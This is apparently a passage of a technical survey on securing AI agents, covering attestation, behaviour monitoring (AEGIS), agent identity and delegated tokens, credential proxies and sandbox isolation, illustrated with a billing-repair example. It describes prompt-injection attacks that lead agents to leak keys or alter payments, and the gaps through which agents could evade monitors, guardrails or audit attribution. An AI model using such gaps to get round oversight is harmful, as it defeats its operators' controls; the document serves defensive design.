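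Bodea and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that a user who accepts a report has received a result from a genuine Omega machine. The proof assumes the hardware's reports are sound. Omega's threat model also assumes that a component keeps behaving as measured after its check, and excludes physical and side-channel attacks.

Omega also needs a policy layer because attestation does not restrict what an agent does. A rule can name the permitted tools, servers and arguments, limit the number of calls, or require a person's consent. The orchestrator uses the policy engine Open Policy Agent to evaluate the rules outside the agent's memory. For the billing repair, a rule could allow one call to `apply_migration`, and only after the engineer agrees.

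The researchers tested these rules against five kinds of injected instruction, including orders to email out API keys and to change a payment amount. The attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials without the rules and in none with them. But the researchers wrote each rule for the attack it had to stop, used mock tools, and relied on a person to refuse the altered payment. The rules also only partly restored the agent's usefulness. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model, the agent made the correct tool call in 99% of tasks on clean input, 71% on hostile input without the rules, and 81% on hostile input with them.

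Omega's test machine had two 96-core AMD processors, 1.5 terabytes of memory and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. On a set of web tasks with a small Llama model, Omega ran each turn of the agent loop 5% to 20% faster than a setup that gave every agent its own protected virtual machine, but on average 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers. An agent started in about 0.1 seconds, and many agents together used roughly a tenth of the memory they needed in separate protected machines. A policy check took about 40 milliseconds, while the model took 1.67 seconds to respond.

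However, the prototype ran without the privilege levels or the measured boot. Bodea and colleagues estimated from a separate measurement that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. The speed figures may therefore be accurate, but the tests did not show that the isolation between agents works.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

A customer who uses somebody else's agent may want proof only that a public guardrail (a program that screens the agent's messages or actions) was in use. Jin and colleagues built a system for cases where the customer wants this proof and the developer wants to keep the agent's prompt secret.

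The developer puts the guardrail in a wrapper program inside an AWS Nitro Enclave, which measures the wrapper at startup. The wrapper then loads the secret agent, which the enclave does not measure, and passes all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail. For a request $x$ and a response $r$, it computes

$$d = H(x, r)$$

and asks for an attestation document that contains both $d$ and the wrapper's measurement. The customer builds the public wrapper, compares its hash with the measurement, and recomputes $d$ from the messages. In simulated attacks, the customer's check caught all 10 attempts with an altered guardrail and all 200 attempts with an altered response or document.

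Running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in the enclave slowed responses and guardrail checks by 25% to 38%. Producing the proof took another tenth of a second. The rented server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one that could run the same agent, mainly because an enclave has to hold its whole system in memory.

The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail can still make the wrong decision. In the tests, the Llama Guard 3 model recognised only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of the content it flagged as unsafe was safe. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and search for harmful answers that it lets through, which would then carry a valid proof. The customer may not know which guardrail model made the decision, because the test system called Llama Guard through an outside service and the enclave measured only the code that made the call,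 not the model's weights.

If the agent in the billing repair can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to alter or bypass the guardrail after the enclave has measured it. Jin and colleagues suggest loading the agent only as prompt text that cannot execute. A coding agent loaded this way would have to run its scripts in a separate sandbox that the proof does not cover. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) notes that the proof is also separate from policy enforcement. The proof can make a policy checker's decisions verifiable, but someone still has to write the policy.

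### Attesting behaviour instead of code

The systems described so far compare software or settings with approved versions. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) proposes comparing an agent's observed actions with its authorized job. The paper's system, AEGIS, is for supercomputers, where many researchers share files and machines. An agent may hold valid credentials for several projects, so after a prompt injection it can read data from a project outside its job without breaking any access rule.

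AEGIS gives each job a profile of permitted behaviour, which covers files, network addresses, tools, running time and the amount of data the agent may send. A person can write the profile, start from a template, or let a language model draft it from the task description. AEGIS then works in a cycle:

1. Small monitoring programs in the Linux kernel record when the agent opens a file, reads or writes data, connects to an address or starts a program.
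2. Once a second, a collector on the machine signs a bundle of these records and sends it to a central verifier.
3. The verifier compares the records with the profile. It also looks for links between agents, such as one agent reading a file that another has just written.
4. Depending on the severity of a violation, AEGIS slows the job, removes its access to shared files, pauses it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

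The researchers staged four attacks. In three, they hid instructions in a shared data file, a shared temporary directory or the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, two agents cooperated to move data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about half a second, mostly because the researchers launched the attacks midway through the one-second interval between checks. Checking ten times a second cut the delay to 50 milliseconds and raised the verifier's processor use from 0.04% to 0.44%. Recording added 28% to the running time in a stress test that only read files.

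On recorded versions of the same attacks, network monitoring, file auditing and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four. But AEGIS's detectors closely match the test attacks. When Li and colleagues switched off any one of four specialised detectors, AEGIS missed only the attack that detector was responsible for. The result is therefore weak evidence of how AEGIS would handle a fifth kind of attack.

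AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 legitimate actions in six workflows, including some with cooperating agents and some that came close to their data limits. The sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare. If the actions had been an independent random sample, a true false-alarm rate of $q$ would give no alarms with probability $(1-q)^{42}$. This probability is 0.05 when $q \approx 0.069$, so the data are compatible with a rate of almost 7%. At that rate, about 94% of forty-step repairs would raise at least one false alarm.

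A profile for the billing repair could allow the agent to read the service's logs and connect to the database, and forbid connections to unknown addresses. AEGIS would detect an attempt to send the customer table to an outside server. It would probably not detect a migration that drops the wrong column, because the kernel records show the connection to the permitted database but not the commands sent over it. Since AEGIS acts only after a violation, the agent could also delete a table before the next bundle reached the verifier. In the staged attacks, the agents sent 50 to 519 bytes before detection, but a real attacker could send far more in half a second.

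Evidence about an agent's behaviour can be trusted only if there is also evidence about the code that collects it. Li and colleagues assume that the kernel and collector are uncompromised, since an attacker who controlled either could sign a false record of the agent's actions. A TEE could partly address this by measuring both at startup, so that the verifier knows which software is reporting those actions.

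### Between the check and the action

Some time passes between every check and the action that relies on it. Suppose the key service approves the worker at ten o'clock and the agent applies the migration forty minutes later. In between, an attacker might take over the worker, or the chip maker might revoke the firmware because of a newly discovered flaw. Repeating the attestation shortens this interval.

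*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes dividing a run into epochs, with one remote attestation per epoch and a quick local check of the policy's hash before each action. Sharma estimates that a remote attestation takes 200 milliseconds or more, so attesting before each of a thousand actions would add at least 200 seconds. If those actions were spread over half an hour, 60-second epochs would require only 30 attestations, adding about six seconds. However, an attacker might have up to a minute before the next attestation. The design fails closed, so a worker that loses its connection for longer than an epoch stops acting. Sharma has checked a small model of the design by computer but has not tested it on production hardware.

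Repeated attestation detects only changes that appear in the evidence, such as a restart from another image or firmware that no longer matches the updated reference values. Sharma acknowledges a related limit in EHV, where a harmful action that satisfies the rules still gets a signed record showing no violation. The company could instead request evidence at the most important moments, such as just before the migration, and combine it with a fresh check of the action itself.

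The machine that passes the check may also differ from the one that receives the data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted network connection. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented an attack in which a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

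According to SC Media, the protocol is weak because it checks the software's integrity but not the server's location. The key service in the billing repair doesn't depend on the connection in the same way, because it encrypts the database key with the public key in the attestation quote.

### When the hardware's guarantees fail

All of this evidence depends on the processor protecting its secrets and signing only true measurements. In 2025, three physical attacks broke the secrecy of protected memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on Intel servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended WireTap's approach to current servers with DDR5. All three require installing a device between the processor and its memory.

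TEE.fail extracted keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with equipment that costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). In some cases these were the attestation keys of fully updated machines, so the attack undermines attestation as well as secrecy. TEE.fail also used stolen keys to run AI workloads outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

Intel and AMD say that physical attacks like these are out of scope for their products' protections. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the position the company took on the two earlier attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no mitigations. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

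A software update could not remove the cause. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that these processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way each time, and that changing this requires new hardware.

Another physical attack followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that the processors cannot detect whether encrypted memory is current, so an attacker can make them accept old data as new. The attacker needs $159 in parts, one brief visit to the machine and control of its host software. On Intel TDX, the attack gave a rogue virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one and obtained a valid report. A cloud provider that did this could present its own software as release 41, and the company's key service would send it the database key.

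How much these attacks matter depends on who can reach the server. *TEE Anchor* notes that well-guarded data centres resist them better, and proposes that an organisation endorse its machines. A key service could then withhold keys from a genuine processor in an unknown location. But the company would again have to trust the operator, which it hoped to avoid by using a TEE. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a technician, a supplier or a government could provide the necessary access.

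Physical security does not help against attacks that run entirely in software, and researchers published several of these against AMD SEV-SNP in 2026. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged host software can recover data from a protected virtual machine. Both attacks come from the kind of attacker that SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand.

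*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software attack on Milan, an older generation of AMD processors, that extracts the secret seed from which the chip derives its signing keys. An attacker who has the seed can derive the key for any firmware version, so an outdated machine could pass as an updated one. The chip's quotes would not reveal the theft. Updating the firmware would not undo it, so the company's key service would have to refuse that chip by its identifier.

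## Identity and credentials for an agent acting on someone's behalf

Attestation does not identify the engineer who asked for the repair or limit what the agent does in that engineer's name. For that, the company can give the agent a workload identity, a short-lived credential that a running program receives after checks on what it is and where it is running. The company can add a separate token that records whose task the agent is doing and what that person allowed.

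### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's login. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as common among both people who give agents their passwords and developers who run agents under their own accounts. The engineer in the billing repair may also be able to issue refunds and read every customer's records. An agent with the engineer's login could then do both, although the repair requires neither. The logs would also record the agent's actions under the engineer's name.

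When agents share a service account, the logs don't identify the engineer, and the account needs enough permissions for every repair that anyone might request. Such accounts often come with a static API key, which works for anyone who has a copy. NIST notes that people leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, which coding agents read. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) call static keys an antipattern for agent identity in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a proposal to the IETF from engineers at AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies. The keys usually last a long time, are hard to replace and do not show who is using them.

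*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a way to identify agents' actions in AWS audit logs when the agents run on engineers' laptops. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex put a session identifier in an environment variable when they start a tool. If the company's login service adds that identifier to the engineer's token, AWS can record it in its audit log. Steele acknowledges that the method depends on agents not hiding, and a script could presumably clear the variable before calling AWS. The agent also keeps all of the engineer's permissions.

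### The confused deputy

A program can do harm with permissions it holds legitimately. Norm Hardy named this the confused deputy problem in 1988. His example was a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics into a system directory and let users name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user could not write to that file directly, but the compiler could, so the operating system allowed the write and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

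A shared agent can become a confused deputy when a person with few permissions asks it for something that the agent may read but they may not, such as a colleague's salary. The payroll service answers the request because it comes from an authorized account. A token that names the person behind the request prevents this by letting the payroll service check that person's permissions too.

In the other case, the misleading text comes from a third party, like the customer who hid an instruction in a company name. The agent is working for the engineer when it reads that text, so a token naming the engineer is still valid. Delegation cannot prevent the agent from being misled here, but it can reduce what a misled agent is able to do, so the number of permissions in the token matters as much as the name.

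### How SPIFFE and SPIRE issue an identity

Before anyone can delegate a task to the agent, the agent needs an identity of its own. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a specification for naming programs and giving them credentials. A name looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://billing.example/agents/repair`. SPIRE is the software that most directly implements the specification. It has a central server, which signs certificates, and a small helper program on every machine. (SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an agent, but it contains no language model.)

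An administrator first registers the name with a set of conditions, such as a Kubernetes namespace, a service account and a container image. SPIRE then works as follows:

1. **Node check.** When a machine joins, the helper proves to the server which machine it is on. On AWS, it can use the instance identity document, a description of the rented server that AWS signs, as Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* notes. Other machines can use evidence from a TPM.
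2. **Workload check.** The harness connects to the helper through a local socket, without a password. The helper asks the kernel which process is at the other end and asks Kubernetes which Pod that process belongs to. It compares the answers with the registered conditions.
3. **Certificate.** If they match, the harness receives a private key and a certificate that contains its SPIFFE name. By default, the certificate lasts an hour.
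4. **Renewal.** About halfway through that hour, the helper supplies a new key and certificate. If the administrator has deleted the registration in the meantime, the harness gets no replacement.

The harness is issued a certificate based on facts about where it is running, so nobody has to put a secret in the image or its configuration. It can present this certificate when it opens an encrypted connection, and the service at the other end presents its own.

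These checks identify a process or a container, but nothing smaller. If three agents share one process, as kagent's agents first did, the kernel returns the same information for all three, and they get the same certificate. An agent that repairs the billing service in the morning and the payroll service in the afternoon also gets the same certificate for both tasks. The harness can record the tasks separately, but SPIRE does not check those records.

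Code that the agent writes is a worse problem. If `repair.py` runs in the harness's container and can reach the socket, it can probably get the harness's certificate by requesting it. SPIRE can also check a hash of the program file, but here that file is the Python interpreter, whose hash is the same for every script. The company therefore has to run the agent's scripts in a separate sandbox that cannot reach the socket.

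Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, so agents running in the same process cannot share one. The identifier stays the same when the agent's credentials change, so it suits an audit log but does not describe the agent's current task. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Trust Enforcement for Autonomous AI Systems*, adds that SPIFFE deliberately leaves permissions to the services that receive the certificate, so the repair agent's valid certificate does not determine whether it may delete a row.

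### Delegating part of the engineer's authority

Permissions are usually delegated through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without that person's password. An authorization server issues a token, and other services accept it in place of a login. The IETF extended the standard in January 2020 with token exchange (RFC 8693), in which a program trades one token for another.

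The program sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the person, and can add an actor token, which represents the program. The server then issues a new token. Under impersonation, this token identifies only the person, so the receiving service cannot detect that a program is involved. Under delegation, it identifies the person in the `sub` field and the program in the `act` field. An agent should use delegation, since impersonation would have the same effect as borrowing the person's login.

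Each exchange is also a chance to remove permissions. Let $S_0$ be the engineer's permissions, $R_1$ the ones that the harness requests, and $P_1$ the most that company policy allows this agent. The server should then grant

$$S_1 = S_0 \cap R_1 \cap P_1,$$

and the next exchange should start from $S_1$ in place of $S_0$, so that no hop can add a permission. RFC 8693 lets a program ask for less but does not impose this rule. The company has to configure its authorization server to apply it.

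In the billing repair, permissions pass through two hops. At the first, the engineer logs in and starts the task, and the harness exchanges the engineer's token and its own SPIFFE credential for a token that the company's internal tools accept. The agent reads the logs, edits the code and tests migration 212. The harness sends the migration to a small service that applies database changes. At the second hop, that service exchanges the agent's token for one that the production database accepts.

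| Permission | Engineer | Agent after hop 1 | Migration service after hop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the billing service's logs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edit a copy of its code and run tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change production tables | Every billing table | `invoices`, through the migration service only | Apply migration 212 to `invoices` |
| Read customer records | Yes | No | No |
| Issue refunds | Yes | No | No |
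| Time limit | The login session | Two hours | Five minutes |

The last token would contain roughly these fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "engineer-38",
  "aud": "production-billing-db",
  "scope": "apply:invoices:212",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://billing.example/migrations",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://billing.example/agents/repair" }
  }
}
```

The database can log the whole chain, from the engineer to the repair agent to the migration service. Under RFC 8693, it can base its access decision on the engineer and the migration service, but not on earlier actors such as the repair agent, which are included only for information. The `aud` field names the service that may accept the token. The agent's own token has a different `aud` value, so the database would reject it if the agent skipped the migration service.

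The agent now has no token that allows it to copy the customer table, even if the hostile log line leads it to try. The line could still lead the agent to write a migration that marks every invoice as paid. The database would accept that change because every token is valid and the permission covers migration 212, whatever its contents.

Somebody also has to decide what $R_1$ contains. The engineer asked the agent to find out why invoices have stopped, but didn't list the permissions it would need. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn such a request into a list of permissions, but leave the method out of scope. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to give an agent the fewest necessary permissions when nobody can fully predict its actions. A company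 can start with permission to read and test, and issue the migration token only once there is a migration to inspect. The extra exchange is a small burden compared with the damage that an unused permission could do.

### Binding a token to a key

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. If the agent's token ended up in a log file, anyone who could read the file could use it until it expired. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the IETF published as RFC 9449 in 2023, addresses this by putting a hash of the harness's public key in the token. With each request, the harness uses its private key to sign a proof that contains the web address, the method and the time. A thief who copies the token but not the private key cannot produce the proof.

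An attacker inside the harness can still make it sign requests or copy the key. A DPoP proof also doesn't cover the request body, so a compromised relay could replace the migration's text without invalidating the proof. Kasselman and colleagues describe an alternative in which the program signs parts of the web request, including a hash of its body. This signature stays with the request even if a gateway ends the encrypted connection and starts a new one, unlike a certificate presented when the connection opens.

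### Keeping the secret outside the sandbox

Some services accept only a password or an API key, not SPIFFE certificates or delegated tokens. Kasselman and colleagues state that the model must never have access to such credentials, because a prompt injection could get it to reveal them. Keeping them out of the prompt isn't enough if the agent can read them by running `printenv` or opening a configuration file. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, September 2026) reports on flaws in AWS's development kit for agents that could let attackers run commands in an agent's sandbox and reach AWS credentials.

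A credential proxy keeps the secret out of the sandbox altogether. For a web request, it works like this:

1. Code in the sandbox sends the request without a credential, or with a placeholder.
2. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, identifies the sandbox from its connection and checks that it may use the destination.
3. The proxy fetches the secret, adds it to the request and sends the request on over an encrypted connection.
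4. The proxy returns the response to the sandbox.

For a database, the proxy logs in itself and passes the agent's queries through. Sharif's design goes further by having the proxy fetch a credential for a single operation and then discard it. In the billing repair, the proxy would also request the database key from the key service, so that the attestation evidence covers the proxy and the key never enters the agent's sandbox.

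The proxy must check destinations strictly, because if it added the key to requests for any address, the agent could send the key to an attacker's server. A permitted service can also leak the key, for example through a debugging page that repeats the headers it received. The engineer can defeat the protection too, by pasting a password into the conversation when the agent asks for one. NIST warns about this when discussing the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. MCP lets a tool's server request more input from the user during a task.

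*Workload identity*, from the sandbox rental company E2B, describes a private beta in which code in the sandbox receives a short-lived token that only one named outside service should accept. The code can exchange this token for temporary cloud credentials. AWS (2025) introduced similar tokens for programs on its platform that call outside services. These tokens are safer than a permanent key, but code in the sandbox can still read them and send them elsewhere. A proxy avoids that but adds another component that handles every request and holds every secret.

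An agent that reaches a database through a proxy can misuse its access just as easily as one that holds the password. If the proxy accepts `DELETE FROM invoices` from the agent, the invoices are deleted. The proxy does prevent an attacker from stealing the password from the agent and using it later from another machine. Any misuse has to pass through the proxy, where the company can record it and stop it. Bu (2026), in a message to the IETF working group on workload identity, argues for separating the part of an agent that plans in natural language from the part that uses credentials. The second part can then enforce its own, narrower policy, even after a prompt injection has misled the planner.

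### Expiry and revocation in long tasks

Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen credential works. If a certificate lasts for a time $T$ and the program replaces it after $T/2$, the current certificate has between $T/2$ and $T$ left. An attacker who copies it and its key at a random moment can use them for $3T/4$ on average, or 45 minutes with SPIRE's one-hour default. An attacker who keeps access to the program also gets every renewed certificate.

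Agents often run longer than their credentials last. If the migration is ready at six in the evening and waits until nine the next morning for approval, the agent's two-hour token will have expired. A 24-hour token would avoid the interruption, but it would leave the permission open overnight, when nobody needs it. The harness can instead save the task without the token and request a new token after the approval. The engineer's login has probably expired too, so the person who approves the change should log in at that point. The authorization server can then check whether that person still works on the billing system.

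Stopping an agent before its token expires is harder. A service can check a signed token quickly without contacting the authorization server, but it may then accept a token that the server has already revoked. The service could instead ask the server about every token, which delays each request, or subscribe to a feed of revocations. Sharif proposes a signed feed with numbered entries, so that an attacker cannot hide a revocation by replaying an old copy. In Sharif's design, the gates refuse requests when they cannot reach the feed, so an outage of the feed would stop every agent in the company.

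Revoking one token may also leave others in use. RFC 8693 treats an exchange as a single event, so cancelling the agent's token does not automatically cancel the token that the migration service received in exchange for it. This is a good reason to make the last token expire after five minutes. However, databases typically check a credential at login and keep the connection open after the credential expires. To stop the repair at once, the company has to block new tokens, revoke the old ones and close the agent's open database sessions.

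### Standards, drafts and AWS's preview

Companies can already build most of this from established parts. OAuth 2.0, token exchange and DPoP are published IETF standards. SPIFFE comes from CNCF, not the IETF, but Kasselman and colleagues describe it as widely deployed and mature. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by a co-author of their proposal, calls the problem an "assembly gap", meaning that the standards exist but implementers lack an agreed way to combine them. That description is fair for identity and token formats, but less convincing for turning a spoken task into a list of permissions, which the proposal leaves open.

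The proposal has more backing than most because the IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, adopted it and replaced it in September 2026 with a working-group draft. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved it. The proposal also relies on WIMSE credential formats that were still drafts. Sharif's document is an individual draft, which anyone may submit, and the "Standards Track" status in its header is only what the author intends.

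NIST is at an earlier stage. Its concept paper proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards apply to agents inside companies, with software development and deployment as one possible use. It left out agents from untrusted outside sources. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, summarises those comments and invites more on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI", for Super Intelligence, is the US administration's term for AI.) The centre has not yet published a project description, and its planned practical guide will come after that.

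AWS announced its own per-agent identities on December 1, 2026. The preview builds SPIFFE into Identity and Access Management (IAM), the system that controls permissions in AWS accounts. 林 (2026) reports in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* that AWS compares a program's actual environment with an identity template before it issues a credential, much as SPIRE does. The preview supports AWS's managed Kubernetes service and two parts of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Tokens last at most an hour. Certificates last 12 hours by default, and administrators can shorten that to one hour. They should probably do so for an agent that can change production data, because a stolen 12-hour certificate would work for nine hours on average if AWS replaced certificates at the halfway point, as SPIRE does.

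KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* quotes AWS's aim of giving each agent "no more access than the person it's working for". That limit is loose for the billing repair, because the engineer can issue refunds and the agent has no reason to. KBY Technologies also points out that an agent running under a broad role has all of that role's permissions, whatever identity the agent has.

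## Isolating the code an agent runs

A credential proxy keeps the database password away from the agent, but it doesn't limit what else the agent's scripts can reach. When the billing agent writes and runs `repair.py`, the script can read every file, use every device and contact every address that its environment allows. A sandbox restricts which files, devices and addresses are available to the script.

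A program has to make a system call to a kernel to open a file or a network connection. Linux has hundreds of these calls, and a bug in the code that handles one of them may let a program take over the machine. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel receives the calls and how much of the host's kernel a hostile script can still reach. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, so a company should expect a capable attack on whichever sandbox it chooses.

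### Keeping the harness outside

Putting the whole agent in one sandbox would be simple, but `repair.py` could then ask for the harness's credentials.

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents tools that sandbox only the commands a coding agent issues. The agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, runs as usual, while each command runs in a separate Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and hosts the user allows. The three prototypes are built on WebAssembly, Apple's containers and the machine emulator QEMU. All three use the same protocols, so a user can switch sandboxes without changing the agent. Any file-editing tool built into the harness must also work inside the sandbox, or the model could use it to change files outside.

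In the billing repair, the harness and its policy checks stay outside the sandbox. The sandbox holds a copy of the code, the tests and any scripts the agent writes, but no credentials.

### Operating-system sandboxes

The lightest sandbox is an ordinary process with some of its rights removed. On Linux, seccomp limits the system calls a process can make, and Landlock limits the files and network ports it can use. Seatbelt imposes similar limits on macOS. The process cannot lift these restrictions later, and any program it starts inherits them.

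The script still shares the host's kernel. The kernel checks each call against the rules and executes the permitted ones itself, so a flaw in the kernel code that handles a permitted call can expose the whole machine.

These checks slow programs very little. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox made from Landlock and seccomp, measured the speed of the in-memory database Redis with 50 simultaneous clients. Redis ran as fast inside the sandbox as outside it. In a Docker container, it reached about 76% of that speed, and its slowest requests took roughly three times as long. Docker's network layer probably causes much of this slowdown, so the gap should be smaller for a script that only reads files and computes.

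An operating-system sandbox can be at least as strong as a container, because both depend on the same kernel and a strict list of permitted calls may give an attacker fewer ways to exploit it. *SideKernel* (2026) also does not settle whether Seatbelt is stronger than a virtual machine, since that depends on which attacks the user expects.

### Containers

Kernel features called namespaces restrict what a container can see of the machine, and control groups limit its memory and processor use. Docker also restricts system calls with a seccomp list, but the list is loose. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, count 361 system calls that it permits unconditionally, all of which go to the host's kernel.

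*The Good, the Bad, and the Container* (Wiederhake, 2026) lists three Linux kernel flaws reported in 2026 to show why isolation matters. One had been in the kernel since 2011, and a public exploit for it gives any local user full control of the machine in five seconds. Another, Copy Fail, dates from 2017.

Red Hat (2026) tried Copy Fail on three Pods that ran the same coding agent with different isolation. Copy Fail is a flaw that lets a program alter the host's in-memory copy of a file it is only allowed to read, and containers started from the same image share that copy. The first Pod was a standard container with OpenShell, an NVIDIA sandbox that combines Landlock, seccomp and a network proxy. The second used Kata Containers, which puts each Pod in a small virtual machine, and the third used both OpenShell and Kata. Red Hat also tried to send a Pod's environment variables, including its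 API keys, to another server.

| Attack | OpenShell in a container | Kata only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | Altered a file seen by another container | No effect | No effect |
| Sending secrets out | Blocked | Secrets leaked | Blocked |

Copy Fail worked with every OpenShell protection switched on, because those protections rely on the flawed kernel. An attacker could use the same method to alter the sandbox's enforcement code in memory. Kata stopped Copy Fail but did not prevent the secrets from leaking, because it does not restrict where a Pod can send data.

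Red Hat ran the attack commands directly instead of waiting for a model to obey an injected instruction, so the results do not depend on the model. However, the results come from a single exploit, and Red Hat sells the Kata product. Red Hat also argues that blocking the vulnerable kernel interface with seccomp would break encryption software, but a company whose agent runs no such software could still block the interface.

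### User-space kernels

gVisor puts a second kernel between the script and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that receives the script's system calls and answers most of them itself. When it needs something from the host, it makes its own calls, and a seccomp filter limits those to 84, according to Andronchik and Lokhmakov.

The script still shares the host's kernel but cannot call it directly. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the Sentry controls only the Sentry, and needs a second flaw, reachable through those 84 calls, to break into the host. Copy Fail would not work here unless the Sentry passed the relevant calls on to the host's kernel.

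This extra layer slows down work that makes many system calls. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents running under gVisor, which added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and about 20% to 40% to sequential file reads. The delay hardly mattered because the agents spent most of their time waiting for a model, which took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. The slower file reads would matter more for a billing repair that runs a large test suite.

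### MicroVMs

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The script's system calls go to that kernel, not the host's, and the processor hands control to the host when the guest attempts something only the host may do. A host program called the virtual machine monitor gives the guest simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card. AWS's monitor, Firecracker, simulates only five devices. Kata Containers wraps a microVM so Kubernetes can manage it like a container.

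A flaw in the guest's kernel exposes only that sandbox. To reach the host, an attacker also needs a flaw in the virtual machine monitor, the host's virtualisation code or the processor. *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses Firecracker because it starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine, and because the host can choose which communication channels the guest gets.

How well a microVM protects the host also depends on the product around it. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five sandbox products on one server, each with its default settings. They counted the different system calls each product made to the host while running a data-analysis script, and ran 28 checks for host details that a script could read.

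| Product | Boundary | Host calls used | Calls the filter permits | Host details leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | 62 | No filter | 10 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 84 | 2 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | No filter | 0 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 55 | 0 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown | 1 |

The types of isolation boundary rank in the expected order, but some products weaken theirs. Daytona runs its container in a privileged mode that disables Docker's seccomp profile, and a script inside can read the serial numbers of the host's disks. Arrakis used the fewest host calls, but it lets any program in the sandbox open a device for starting more virtual machines, which gives an attacker more code to probe. The self-hosted version of E2B had kept the same default Firecracker release for 399 days. Nobody has published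 a vulnerability in libkrun, which Microsandbox is built on, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat that as missing evidence because no one has tested libkrun systematically.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how much host code an attacker can reach, not how many bugs that code contains. They did not run exploits, and they left out attacks between customers on the same server and side channels, in which one program infers another's data from the shared processor's timing or caches. AWS Labs' *Agent Sandbox on EKS*, a guide to running agents on AWS's managed Kubernetes service, lists hardware side channels among the threats that a microVM protects against. This overstates the protection, because two microVMs on the same processor core still share its caches.

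### Confidential virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine runs inside a TEE, which protects the guest from the host, while the other boundaries protect the host from the guest. A confidential virtual machine therefore contains `repair.py` no better than an ordinary one does.

The guest and host share the processor and its firmware, and a flaw in either can expose the guest's secrets, as the 2026 attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP showed. The encryption also does not separate programs inside the same guest, so if the harness and the script share one confidential machine, the company needs another boundary between them, as in Omega.

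### Start time, memory and speed

According to Pillar Security, a vendor of AI security tools, the sandbox service Daytona starts a container in about 90 milliseconds, and another service, E2B, starts a microVM in about 150. In a post on Google's cloud blog, *gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE*, Kim and Moritz (2026) report starting 100,000 gVisor sandboxes in 17.3 seconds. Firecracker's website advertises that its microVMs start in under 125 milliseconds and use less than 5 MiB of extra memory each, and that one host can create up to 150 per second.

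| Boundary | Start time | Memory or speed cost | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock and seccomp | – | No measurable loss on Redis | May 2026, *Sandlock* |
| Docker container | – | 24% loss on Redis | May 2026, *Sandlock* |
| Daytona container | 90 ms | – | Undated, Pillar Security |
| gVisor | – | 2–5 ms per connection, 20–40% on file reads | March 2026, *Caging the Agents* |
| gVisor, first Pod on a machine | 60–90 s | – | Undated, AWS Labs |
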